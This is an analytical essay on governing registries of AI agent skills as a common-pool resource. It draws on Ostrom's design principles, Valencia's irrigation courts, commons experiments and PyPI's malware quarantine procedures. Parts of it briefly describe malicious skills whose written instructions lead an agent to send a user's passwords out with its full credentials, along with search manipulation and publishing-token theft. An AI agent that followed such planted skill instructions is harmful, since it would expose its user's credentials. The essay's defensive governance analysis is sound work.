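# Governing Community Registries of AI Agent Capabilities as a Common-Pool Resource

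## Agent registries and what in them can be used up

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and using other programs. Some of its abilities come with the model. Its owner installs others later, often from a registry, a shared catalogue where publishers list capabilities and users or their agents find and install them. Programmers have long taken ordinary software packages from registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Registries of agent capabilities are much newer, and some have grown very quickly. Xiong and Zhang found in *After the Party* (2026) that ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, held 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June.

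Almost anyone can publish in such a registry, and attackers have done so. Keeping it trustworthy takes work that benefits all its users, including those who do none of the work. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied similar problems in fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and groundwater basins. Users managed many of these together, without a private owner or a government in charge. Whether her findings apply to agent registries depends on what in a registry can run out.

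### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. A few dozen products now read it, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, according to GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source office. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues in ordinary prose. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. GW OSPO describes a skill that draws up research budgets for Syracuse University. It contains the university's overhead rates and the US National Institutes of Health salary cap, and an agent can use it to turn a plain-English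 description of a project into a filled-in spreadsheet.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic donated to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. In practice, a skill contains instructions for using tools an agent already has, while an MCP server supplies new ones. A plugin is an installable bundle that can combine skills, commands, MCP servers and other extensions.

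### From a publisher's folder to a user's machine

Suppose a publisher has written a skill for backing up Postgres databases. The skill's name may have at most 64 characters, all lowercase letters, digits or hyphens. Its description may run to 1,024 characters, and the specification recommends including keywords that help an agent recognise a relevant task. To list the skill on ClawHub, the publisher logs in with a GitHub account and runs a command that uploads the folder with a version number. OpenClaw's documentation, *ClawHub*, describes the registry as "open by default", meaning that anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload. In spring 2026 OpenClaw set the minimum age at one week. Automated checks run on the release, and if they hold or block it, it may disappear from the public catalogue, though its owner can still see it. Otherwise the skill has a public page with its files,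 versions, download count, stars and a scan summary.

A user who wants a skill for making backups types a few words into ClawHub's search, or has an agent do so. The search compares meanings by turning texts into lists of numbers and finding the closest matches, so the user need not know the skill's name. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts this with package managers, where a request names a package exactly and the package comes with a typed interface. A skill has no formal statement of what must be true before it runs, what it will change or what else it depends on. OpenClaw advises users to inspect the listing before they install. One more command then copies the skill's folder into the agent's workspace, and the agent loads it in its next session.

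From there the agent loads the skill into its working text in stages. At start-up, it loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It loads the full instructions when it selects the skill for a task, and scripts and reference files only when the task needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling guidance in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it has a form to fill in. A reviewer who reads only the main file therefore misses some of what the agent may act on.

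The skill never receives an account or permissions of its own. The agent follows the skill's instructions with whatever access it already has, so if it can read the user's saved passwords and reach the internet, a bad instruction can make it send those passwords out. *Towards an Agent Operating System* states that skills run with the agent's full credentials. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise writes of "broad local system access". Xiong and Zhang note, however, that authority depends on the host, so the same text can do a great deal on one machine and very little on another where the owner has restricted the agent's tools. The specification's only field for controlling access, an experimental list of pre-approved tools, may work differently from one agent to the next.

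Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action and found at least one kind in 85.06% of them. Signs of running shell commands appeared in 58.08%, and signs of network access in 57.06%. A match does not show what happens when an agent runs the skill, but the results suggest that few skills are so limited that they need no review.

### Four kinds of goods

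Economists sort goods by excludability, which is how easily someone can keep others from using a good, and subtractability, which is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. In 1954, Paul Samuelson distinguished private goods from public goods. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965. In 1977, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added a fourth class, common-pool resources, renamed club goods "toll goods", and treated both properties as matters of degree.

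| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to exclude users | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts |
| Easy to exclude users | Private goods: food, clothing | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

A common-pool resource is one where it is difficult to exclude users and each person's use leaves less for others. Users may therefore take too much, and they may contribute too little to provision, the work and money that create and maintain the resource. A common-pool resource may belong to a government, a company, a community or nobody, so knowing that one project runs ClawHub's servers is not enough to determine what type of resource the registry is.

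### The objection that skills can be copied without loss

A skill is a folder of text that anybody can copy any number of times. ClawHub's listings had collected 62,342,228 downloads by 22 June 2026, and none of those downloads left less for the next user. Under the definition above, the files are public goods and cannot be overused. *Governing a codebase as a commons*, a June 2026 essay by a software developer who compared Ostrom's principles with the rules of three coding projects, concedes that a codebase is not a common resource by Ostrom's own definition.

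The essay replies that the scarce things in a software project are the time of maintainers and reviewers, the coherence of the design, and trust. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) relies on an earlier, more general version of this argument, made by Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom in 2007. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but hosting it, curating it and tracking its origins use up limited labour and capacity. This answers the objection in principle, but it leaves open which parts of a registry are scarce in the relevant way, and some candidates fit that description better than others.

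Reviewers' time is the clearest example of a common-pool resource in these registries. An hour spent on one skill can't be spent on another, and in an open registry any publisher can take up some of that time by uploading. ClawHub grew by 31,776 listings in the 91 days between Xiong and Zhang's two counts. If a person spent ten minutes on each additional listing (a figure chosen only for illustration), the work would take about 58 hours a day, or more than seven people working eight-hour shifts without a day off. Xiong and Zhang point out that, under a fixed review budget, the share of listings that can be inspected to a given depth falls as the registry grows. Users had not made up for the shortage of review, since 77.86% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment. Automated checks let reviewers cover more listings, but a person still has to decide the doubtful cases.

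Good names are scarce in a different way. In May 2026 OpenClaw still documented an install command that took a bare name. Such a command can point to only one listing, so once a publisher had taken "postgres-backup", no other publisher could use it. By November the documented form put the publisher's name first, as in @openclaw/demo. This prefix, called a namespace, lets two publishers use the same skill name. Well-known publisher names are still scarce, but once one has an owner, the registry's operators can easily keep others from using it. Names are therefore a common-pool resource only until someone claims them, after which they are closer to private goods. This fits the argument in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (Rayamajhee and Paniagua, 2021) that a good's type depends partly on the institutions around it.

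Places in search results are subtractable because one listing can rise only if another drops. OpenClaw wrote in May 2026 that ClawHub uses stars and downloads to improve ranking, which gives listings that are already popular a further advantage. In June, the top 1% of listings had 21.36% of downloads and the top tenth had 46.93%, while the bottom half had 18.79%. Ranking may not be the main cause of this concentration, since some skills are more useful than others. Because anyone may publish a listing, anyone can also crowd the results, or compete dishonestly by wording a description so that it matches more searches than the skill deserves. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, lists the manipulation of meaning-based search among the reasons why skill marketplaces need checking as part of their basic infrastructure.

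Bandwidth is the weakest candidate for a resource that can be used up in a skill registry. Each download uses some server capacity, and heavy automated traffic could slow the service for everyone. But skills are small (the specification recommends keeping the main file under 500 lines), and operators can buy more capacity. Bandwidth is therefore mostly a problem of provision, since someone has to pay for that capacity, a problem that operators of the large package registries know well.

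Trust is the hardest to classify and probably matters most. Users are badly placed to judge a skill because, as GW OSPO explains, its author has the expertise and the skill is meant to reduce how much of it the user needs. Users therefore rely on the registry's general reputation, as does every publisher in it, careful or careless. Anyone who discovers a listing that steals passwords has reason to be warier of all the others. The attacker keeps the passwords while the honest publishers share the loss of confidence, and the same combination of private gain and shared loss ruins an unregulated pasture.

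Still, trust in a registry differs from a fish stock because only abuse uses it up. Even a legal catch leaves fewer fish behind, whereas an honest publisher who relies on a registry's reputation leaves it intact or better. The size of the loss from abuse is also uncertain. Of the listings visible on ClawHub in June 2026, more dated from March than from any other month, even though security researchers had reported malicious campaigns there just before March. The reports evidently did not drive publishers away at once, but a count of listings cannot show whether users became more careful.

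A common-pool resource must also be hard to exclude people from. Some company-run marketplaces do not meet this condition and are closer to toll goods, because their operators can shut people out with a log-in page. In an open registry, it is hard to shut out one particular person, because anyone can easily open a new account, and shutting out all strangers would also remove most of what makes the registry worth searching. On balance, the files are public goods, but the review time, visibility and trust that make them usable behave enough like a common pool for Ostrom's work to be worth applying. Names and bandwidth fit this description only in part.

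### Ostrom's eight principles in a registry

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful communities shared, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. In 1990 she set out eight more general design principles, features that long-lasting, self-governed common-pool resources tended to have and failed ones tended to lack. Field studies and laboratory experiments provide evidence on how far these principles hold. For a registry, they would mean roughly the following.

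| Principle | What it would mean in a registry |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone can tell who may publish and which listings the registry covers. |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Executable plugins face different checks from plain text, and those who gain most from the registry contribute most to its upkeep. |
| Collective choice | Most publishers and users can take part in changing the listing rules. |
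| Monitoring | People who use the registry, or who answer to its users, watch both the listings and the accounts behind them. |
| Graduated sanctions | A careless first offence brings a warning, and repeated or serious offences bring removal and then a ban. |
| Conflict resolution | A publisher whose skill has vanished from search can get a quick and cheap hearing. |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Governments, and the company or foundation that owns the servers, let the community make rules of its own. |
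| Nested enterprises | Subregistries, companies and teams add their own selection and checks to those of the central registry. |

*Governing a codebase as a commons* finds that software differs clearly from Ostrom's cases on the costs-and-benefits half of the second principle, because most users of a large public project never contribute to it. The essay rates monitoring as easier in software than in nature, since version histories and automatic tests make it constant and nearly free. That is true of a codebase whose owner decides what to merge, but less so of a registry of instructions in ordinary prose, where the danger may lie in what a sentence leads an agent to do.

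### Pseudonymous members and hostile entrants

Two features set registries apart from the villages and fishing grounds in Ostrom's studies. The first is that members are pseudonymous and replaceable. A villager who cheats on the water schedule is tied to a house and a field, has neighbours who will remember, and cannot return as somebody else. On ClawHub, a publisher is a GitHub account. Ruan (2026) observes in *Governance by Design*, an analysis of the institutions around OpenClaw, that a banned publisher needs only a new account to re-enter. The minimum account age is one week, so a ban keeps a publisher out for at most a week, and someone who has registered spare accounts in advance can return immediately. This weakens several of Ostrom's principles. Membership boundaries are unclear when one person can be many members, sanctions cannot escalate when an offender's record starts afresh,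 and anyone patient enough to collect accounts can cast several votes on the rules.

The other difference is that some entrants have no stake in the registry's future. A fisher who exceeds the quota still needs there to be fish next year, and a small fine works partly as a reminder of that shared interest. But a mild first penalty lets an attacker list a password-stealing skill once with little consequence, and the damage comes with the first installation. Ruan points out that whoever uploaded 1,184 malicious packages to ClawHub faced no economic cost.

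Ruan extends the argument by comparing Ostrom's eight principles with sixteen social functions derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The principles cover eight of these functions, but none covers how a community forms its values and passes them on. Ruan attributes this gap to the settings Ostrom studied, where local people could be presumed to share values already. Ruan concedes that other mappings are possible, and the count depends heavily on Parsons's scheme, but the observation that the principles leave out value formation does not. Graduated sanctions suit members who mostly want to belong, and a registry also needs some way to stop those who don't.

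### The principles in two other papers of 2026

Garrido-Merchán uses Ostrom's eight principles to build a taxonomy. One axis lists five layers of AI that people might hold in common (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy), and the other lists the functions that the principles describe. The resulting grid includes data cooperatives, public computing programmes and openly licensed models, and yields ten recurring types of institution. Garrido-Merchán claims that each layer is subtractable in some respect that matters for governance, even where its content is free to copy. Registries of agent capabilities have no layer of their own, but this claim carries over to them. Garrido-Merchán also argues that collective choice is the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a firm, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, where the rules come from statute.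 By that standard, an open registry is not fully a commons if its owners alone write its policies.

Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, start from the fact that contributors to shared software take nothing out, which was also a difficulty in the case of trust. Contributors do add things, some of them bad. Zhou and Ianchenko therefore treat bugs and malicious code as a "negative" commons, a shared stock that a community wants to shrink, like pollution in a river. They then test Ostrom's principles on two cases, the community that writes the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and the international trade in electronic waste.

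Zhou and Ianchenko read 53 Linux e-mail threads from 2025 in which maintainers, the people responsible for parts of the kernel, had rejected a proposed change. The maintainer suggested a fix in 22 of them, and the contributor's identity or record counted against the change in 12. Penalties range from criticism to bans. In 2021 the kernel's leaders banned everyone with a University of Minnesota address after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs. Zhou and Ianchenko find all eight principles at work in Linux. The Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste, does much worse. Reporting by governments is patchy, and the treaty's sanction has no enforcement arm.

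Two cases cannot show that the principles cause the success, and the paper does not measure how many bugs the kernel's rules keep out. Still, the negative commons describes malicious skills better than the overfished lake does, because the harm in a registry comes from what people add. In the Linux case, strong monitoring requires a maintainer to read every proposed change and approve it before it enters the main kernel. The project has 6,773 contributors a year, all working on one product. Of the listings still on ClawHub, 26,229 were added in March 2026 alone, and each is a separate product. ClawHub's documentation describes automated checks on every release and human moderators who review reports.

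## Valencia's irrigation communities and the evidence for Ostrom's principles

The irrigated farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, is a central case in *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), the book that introduced the eight principles. Ostrom found strong monitoring there that took few resources. In 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two of the area's canals met in a monastery to approve rules on who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals and what fines to charge. Many of the customs behind these rules were already old.

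### Taking turns at the canal

The Turia River feeds eight large canals, which water 16,000 hectares of farmland. More than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Rain is scarce, and before a large dam was completed in 1951, the river could run low for years and then flood. Water rights are tied to the land, and each irrigated plot's share is proportional to its size.

How a farmer uses that claim depends on the water supply. In the rare years of abundance, farmers take what they need whenever their canal is running. Usually water is short, and they take turns from the head of the channel to its tail. On his turn, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, with no time limit, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. In an extreme drought, the crops in greatest need get water first, and the canal's officers increasingly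 decide how long each farmer may irrigate.

Seven of the canals have self-governing communities. Every two or three years the farmers on each canal elect a chief executive, the syndic, who must own and farm land there. He sets the order of water deliveries in a severe shortage, imposes fines and appoints a small staff of guards and ditch-riders to patrol the channels.

### Fines of a few pennies

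The best figures on cheating come from Castellón, a nearby district with similar institutions, where surviving books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. In 42% of cases, someone had tried to get water illegally, and the others involved harm such as wasting water or flooding a road. About two-thirds of offenders appeared only once in a year's book. Of the repeat offenders, 41% appeared twice and 12% more than five times.

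Ostrom used these records to estimate how often farmers stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If each had a turn roughly every two weeks, together they had about 25,000 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those chances. The guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would be only 3.2%.

Few farmers cheated, even though the fines were tiny. The historian Thomas Glick, whose archival work Ostrom drew on, put them at "a few pennies at the most". They varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Stolen water could occasionally save a whole season's crop. Glick told Ostrom that a farmer in real need might find the water worth the fine, which gave a rigid timetable some flexibility. The small fines were backed by a much heavier penalty in the king's court for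 anyone who cheated on a large scale or defied the ditch-rider.

The farmers paid for their own supervision. On the Tormos, a medieval Valencian canal, they gave the syndic's job to the lowest bidder for three years and divided the cost in proportion to their irrigated land. Each bidder had to estimate how many guards he would need. In Castellón the syndic also received two-thirds of every fine, and the accuser received the other third. This reward could encourage false accusations, but the fines were only a few pennies, so the incentive was small.

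### Why watching cost so little

In Valencia, the system of turns let farmers watch one another with almost no extra effort. A farmer about to receive water had to wait near his gate anyway, and from there he could see whether the farmer ahead of him was wasting it. The farmer ahead could see whether the waiting farmer opened his gate too early. Farmers might otherwise have left the watching to others, because whoever confronts a thief takes on the effort and risk alone, while everyone on the canal benefits.

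Ostrom argues that a farmer who watched for cheating also benefited personally. Most farmers would obey the rules if most others did, but nobody wanted to be the only one. A farmer who looked along the canal and saw no cheating learned that he could keep obeying without being taken advantage of. The guards were motivated to be diligent because they shared in the fines and could lose their jobs if the farmers caught them slacking, so if one of these checks failed, the others remained.

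A skill registry has no such queue. Someone who installs a malicious skill may never notice, let alone see what other users have installed. The nearest equivalent to the waiting farmer is a company that inspects a skill before its own staff use it. The company needs the results for itself and could share them with everyone else for little extra effort.

### What a small first fine can do

When a guard catches a first offender, the offence stops and the offender may have to give back what he took. He also learns that the guards are alert and would probably catch others, so he is more confident that his neighbours obey the rules. His neighbours hear about it and gain the same confidence. The offender pays a fine and loses some of his good name. Ostrom thinks this is often enough for someone who normally follows the rules. A heavy fine for one lapse in a desperate season might only make him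 resentful and less willing to cooperate.

Small first penalties also limit the damage from mistaken accusations. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of formal models, models a graduated penalty as a function that increases with the number of a person's past offences. Much of game theory instead uses the "grim trigger", under which a single offence ends cooperation permanently. One false accusation can then end cooperation, whereas a graduated system can recover from the mistake. This supports mild first penalties in a registry whose scanner sometimes flags harmless skills, as long as the registry counts a publisher's offences across all their accounts.

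Some of the Japanese mountain villages in Ostrom's book had a wider range of penalties. A villager who entered the common land out of season might only have to give the patrol some cash and sake, while the most serious offences could lead to ostracism or banishment. A patrolman in the village of Hirano once found thirty intruders, including heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables. They believed the headman had set the opening day too late. As a penalty, they had to donate to the village school. A mass violation like this can be a sign that the rule needs changing, and a mild penalty leaves room to discuss it.

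But Ostrom recognised a limit to graduated sanctions. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, anyone who broke a dike could have gained a great deal and harmed many others, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. She wrote that full compliance is essential where a single offence can do so much damage. Publishing a skill that steals passwords is more like breaking a dike than taking an extra hour of water, because one offence can seriously harm many people.

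### The water court and the levels above the canal

For centuries Valencia's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Its judges are the syndics of the seven canals, and there are no lawyers. A presiding officer questions the parties in front of onlookers, and the court decides at once, according to the rules of the canal where the dispute arose. That canal's syndic takes no part in the decision, which matters because the complaint may be about him or his guards. Murcia, farther south, has about 30 irrigation communities and draws the members of its court by lot each month.

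After the hearings, Valencia's syndics may hold a second meeting on matters that affect all seven canals, such as when to start the low-water procedures. Ostrom calls this kind of layered organization nested enterprises. Farmers on a side channel manage their turns, the canal's community handles guards and maintenance, and the syndics together deal with the river. An upper level can also pool labor, as in her Philippine case. Nine irrigation societies there shared a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroyed every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. Each society ran its own affairs and finances, but they rebuilt the dam together as a federation. In 1980 their members gave about 16,000 days of work to the societies and the federation.

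Historians dispute how far the Spanish farmers governed themselves. *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011) points out that Ostrom relied on works that portrayed these communities as democratic or credited the irrigators with power to change the rules, views most Spanish specialists disagree with. The article concludes that some of her eight principles were at times absent, but finds her theory useful for understanding how the communities worked. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, also called for updating the older accounts.

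Some of Ostrom's own figures support the critics. In Alicante, another of her Spanish cases, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the general assembly, yet 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. The Tribunal de las Aguas states that all members of a Valencian canal community now elect its governing board, but that is weak evidence of how boards were chosen in earlier centuries. Close monitoring and a trusted court may have kept these systems going even where many farmers had no say in the rules.

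### The principles in 77 other cases

Ostrom chose some cases because they had lasted and compared them with others that had failed. She called her list of principles "still quite speculative". *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles more widely by scoring 91 later studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average score was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical works averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from people who were not reporting field evidence.

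Cox and colleagues also took 77 cases from these studies, mostly communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation. For each case they recorded whether management had succeeded and which principles were present, splitting each of three principles into two. The table gives the results for the cases with enough information.

| Condition | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
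|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 (94%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 (85%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Collective choice | 20 of 26 (77%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 (91%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
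| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 (93%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 (76%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 (93%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Recognition of the right to organise | 28 of 31 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 (87%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Every condition was more common among the successes. The difference stands out for two conditions, costs in proportion to benefits and monitors who answer to the users, although each comparison includes ten failed cases or fewer. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference that accountability can make. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not oversee them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

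Graduated sanctions had weaker support. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. The smallest gaps were for nesting and for recognition of the right to organise. Nesting was also the only condition whose link with success was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The table can't show that the principles caused the successes. People who already trust one another may find it easier to look after a forest and to set up a court. Cause and effect can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite research on 95 forests in India, where villages with guards tended to have worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. The coding is another weakness, because Cox and colleagues followed the original researchers' judgements, and a researcher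 who expected to find the principles in a successful community may have been quicker to see them there.

Other critics think the list leaves out the most important condition. Singleton and Taylor, whom Cox and colleagues discuss, argue that Ostrom's successful groups were above all communities of people who were vulnerable to one another, and that this explains why they could meet the principles. If they are right, registries have a serious problem, because a user who installs a stranger's skill is vulnerable to its publisher, who has little to fear in return.

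### Laboratory games

Experiments are better for identifying causes, because the researcher can change one rule and keep the rest the same. In a common-pool resource game, each player decides how much to take from a shared pool. Taking more benefits the individual, but the group earns less if everyone does it. Ostrom ran many such games with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner. In their 1992 experiment, players could talk to one another to decide whether to use sanctions, as Ramalingam notes in *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (2014).

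Ostrom (2000), in the preface to *El gobierno de los bienes comunes*, the Spanish edition of her book, summed up the results of the whole series. Players who could not communicate took too much, close to the level conventional theory predicts. Players who could talk earned substantially more, and when the stakes were low they reached and kept agreements that brought them close to the best possible outcome. With higher stakes, some took more than agreed, which lowered the group's earnings. Players were willing to pay to punish those who took too much. When they openly agreed on shares and penalties, very few broke the agreement, and the results were again close to the best possible.

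These results contradict the view that people will always ruin a shared resource unless an outsider stops them. Juan Camilo Cárdenas obtained similar results in 15 Colombian communities whose members managed real forests and fisheries. He also found that players cooperated less under imperfectly enforced outside rules than when they could talk to each other. Imperfect enforcement is normal in a large registry, so operators may lose some goodwill by imposing rules that publishers had no part in making.

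Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) tested graduated penalties directly in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Players in their game punished one another under either a strict system or a graduated one, in which the penalty depended on the offender's record. Some groups chose their system, and the experimenters imposed one on the others. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term. The experiment found only partial evidence that self-chosen penalties work better than imposed ones, so it supports graduated penalties somewhat more strongly than self-government.

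A known weakness of peer punishment is that some people punish those who cooperate. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues, participants could move between groups with different institutions, and this abuse almost disappeared where an elected judge decided on punishments. Valencia's elected syndics had a similar role. There is reason for a registry that relies on user reports to have an elected judge too, because publishers can report rivals who have done nothing wrong.

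None of these games included a player who joined to wreck the pool, so the experiments are better evidence on how to treat careless or greedy publishers than on how to stop attackers.

### The Apache Incubator

Ostrom's principles can also be tested on software projects. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that houses open-source projects, puts new projects through a programme called the Incubator. According to *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (2026), each project receives mentoring and must build a diverse community of contributors, govern itself transparently, comply with licensing rules and publish regular releases. Projects that prove sustainable graduate into the foundation, and the Incubator retires the others. The arrangement is nested, since each project runs its own affairs within the foundation's rules.

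Apache expects projects to hold their discussions on mailing lists, which gives researchers a record of how each project governed itself. *Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022) extracted statements of rules and norms from contributors' e-mails in 253 young projects, an approach that goes back to a "grammar" of institutions by Sue Crawford and Ostrom. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) explains that this grammar breaks a rule into elements such as the people it covers, the action it concerns and whether they may or must take it. The 2022 study also mapped which developers worked together, and found that the rules and these networks were related and that each added information about a project's progress.

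A project's prospects can be seen early. *Exploring Apache Incubator Project Trajectories with APEX* (2022) builds on earlier research that used data on activity, communication and code contributions to forecast which projects would graduate from the incubator. It presents a dashboard where a project's members can follow its forecast and try to correct a decline. This is a digital form of monitoring by users, and it takes little extra work because the data already exist.

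However, the Apache research is partly circular as evidence for Ostrom's principles, because the Incubator considers how well projects govern themselves when deciding whether to graduate them. All the projects also belong to the same foundation, so there are none without nesting for comparison. GitHub hosts many projects with no foundation above them, but it has no standard definition of sustainability comparable to Apache's. A project can also be sustainable, in the sense of staying active, without keeping out malicious code.

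### How far the principles scale

Several critics doubt that principles drawn from villages can work for much larger systems with many more outside influences. Cox and colleagues could not settle the question, because they had studied only communities. They thought it plausible that proportional costs, conflict resolution, nesting and participation in rule-making would still matter at higher levels.

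In *Design principles for global commons*, the psychologist Paul Stern (2011) examined how well Ostrom's principles apply to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. He listed how these differ from local commons and assessed each principle in turn. He concluded that the principles remain valid to a considerable degree but that the list needs changes and additions. Because he included technological risk, his analysis also bears on malicious skills, the "negative" commons of a registry.

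*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* makes a more confident case for scaling up, based on three arguments. First, many local and global problems are similar in substance. Second, the situation has the same structure at both levels, so the same theoretical principles should apply. Third, a global system that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. The second argument is the weakest for registries, because attackers have no stake in a registry's future. The third applies more easily, because a central registry that made it hard for companies or communities to apply their own checks would lose the people with the most reason to look closely.

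Rapid change may be a bigger obstacle than size. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern observe that local institutions have sustained resources for centuries where communities were stable and had some protection from outside forces, but that they often fail when change is rapid. Valencia's farmers had generations to adjust their rules, while ClawHub nearly doubled in three months. For larger problems, Dietz and colleagues recommend dialogue among those involved, a mix of institutional types, and layered institutions with enough overlap that one can catch problems another misses.

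This advice relies heavily on nesting, which had the weakest statistical support in the 77 cases. But most of those cases were small communities, where a single level of organisation may be enough, and Ostrom proposed nesting only for resources that are part of larger systems. A registry with tens of thousands of listings and publishers around the world is much closer to the resources she had in mind.

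## PyPI: malware reports, a small staff and the cost of a public registry

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main registry for Python software and is run by a non-profit, the Python Software Foundation (PSF). Anyone can open an account and publish there, and it has more than 700,000 projects and over a million users (Maria, 2026, *Dispatch from PyPI Land*). PyPI opened in 2003, and volunteers kept it running for most of its history, according to PyPI (2024). Its administrators have had two decades to develop procedures that agent registries are only now working out, and they publish figures on how well those procedures work.

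### One malware report, from upload to quarantine

In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting programs to language models. The releases stole passwords and keys from any computer that installed them. To publish them, the attackers used LiteLLM's publishing token, a kind of long-lived password, which had leaked through Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's automated builds. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user reported the malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times.

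In 2023, people reported malware by e-mailing an address that reached PyPI's four administrators. One of them would inspect the package and its publisher's history, take action (usually removing the project) and write back, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). In March 2024, PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button to every project's page. Only logged-in users can see it, which helps administrators track reports and prevent abuse. PyPI asks the reporter for a reason and a link to the suspicious file or lines of code. Security researchers can also send reports from their own programs. Administrators decide what to do and may e-mail the reporter about the outcome, according to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). Thirteen users reported the LiteLLM package.

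Until August 2024, administrators dealt with malware mainly by deleting the whole project, and they often barred anyone from reusing its name. Deletion is very hard to reverse, so a mistake could destroy a legitimate project, while hesitation left malware available. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how administrators can now block a project before deciding whether to restore or delete it. The project disappears from the index that installation programs use, and its owner can't change it, but the files stay in place. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, made the controls simple enough to use on a phone, because administrators often have to act at night, at weekends and during holidays.

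Fiedler also suggested letting credible reports trigger a quarantine without an administrator. One version would require two reports from approved security researchers, or one from a researcher and one from an ordinary user. Reports from ordinary users alone would not be enough, so a publisher could not use several accounts to get a rival's package quarantined. By March 2026, PyPI had a system of this kind. The Trivy leak had also exposed a library called telnyx, and reports from trusted researchers triggered its quarantine automatically. The quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, which was slower than for LiteLLM, perhaps because the system had to wait for enough trusted people to report the library.

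### What happens to the project, the account and the owner

The consequences depend largely on whether the publisher is to blame. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. The restored project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI forbids, and its owner fixed the problem after administrators got in touch. Administrators wrote to more than 20 owners explaining how to correct violations.

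The owners of LiteLLM and telnyx were victims, so PyPI helped them replace their tokens and remove the bad releases. Both projects then adopted trusted publishing, which uses a verified build service and leaves no long-lived token to steal. In an earlier attack, in July 2025, phishing e-mails tricked four users into entering their details on a fake PyPI site, and the attackers published two malicious releases of the num2words package. PyPI disabled the four accounts or changed their credentials, revoked the attackers' tokens and removed the releases.

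After a spam campaign, PyPI removed more than 1,500 projects, disabled over 250 accounts and stopped accepting addresses from inbox.ru, the e-mail service involved. Blocking an e-mail service makes it harder for spammers to return under new names, but it also shuts out honest users. PyPI had also blocked Outlook and Hotmail addresses, and readmitted them in 2026 once it could better check the reputation of individual addresses.

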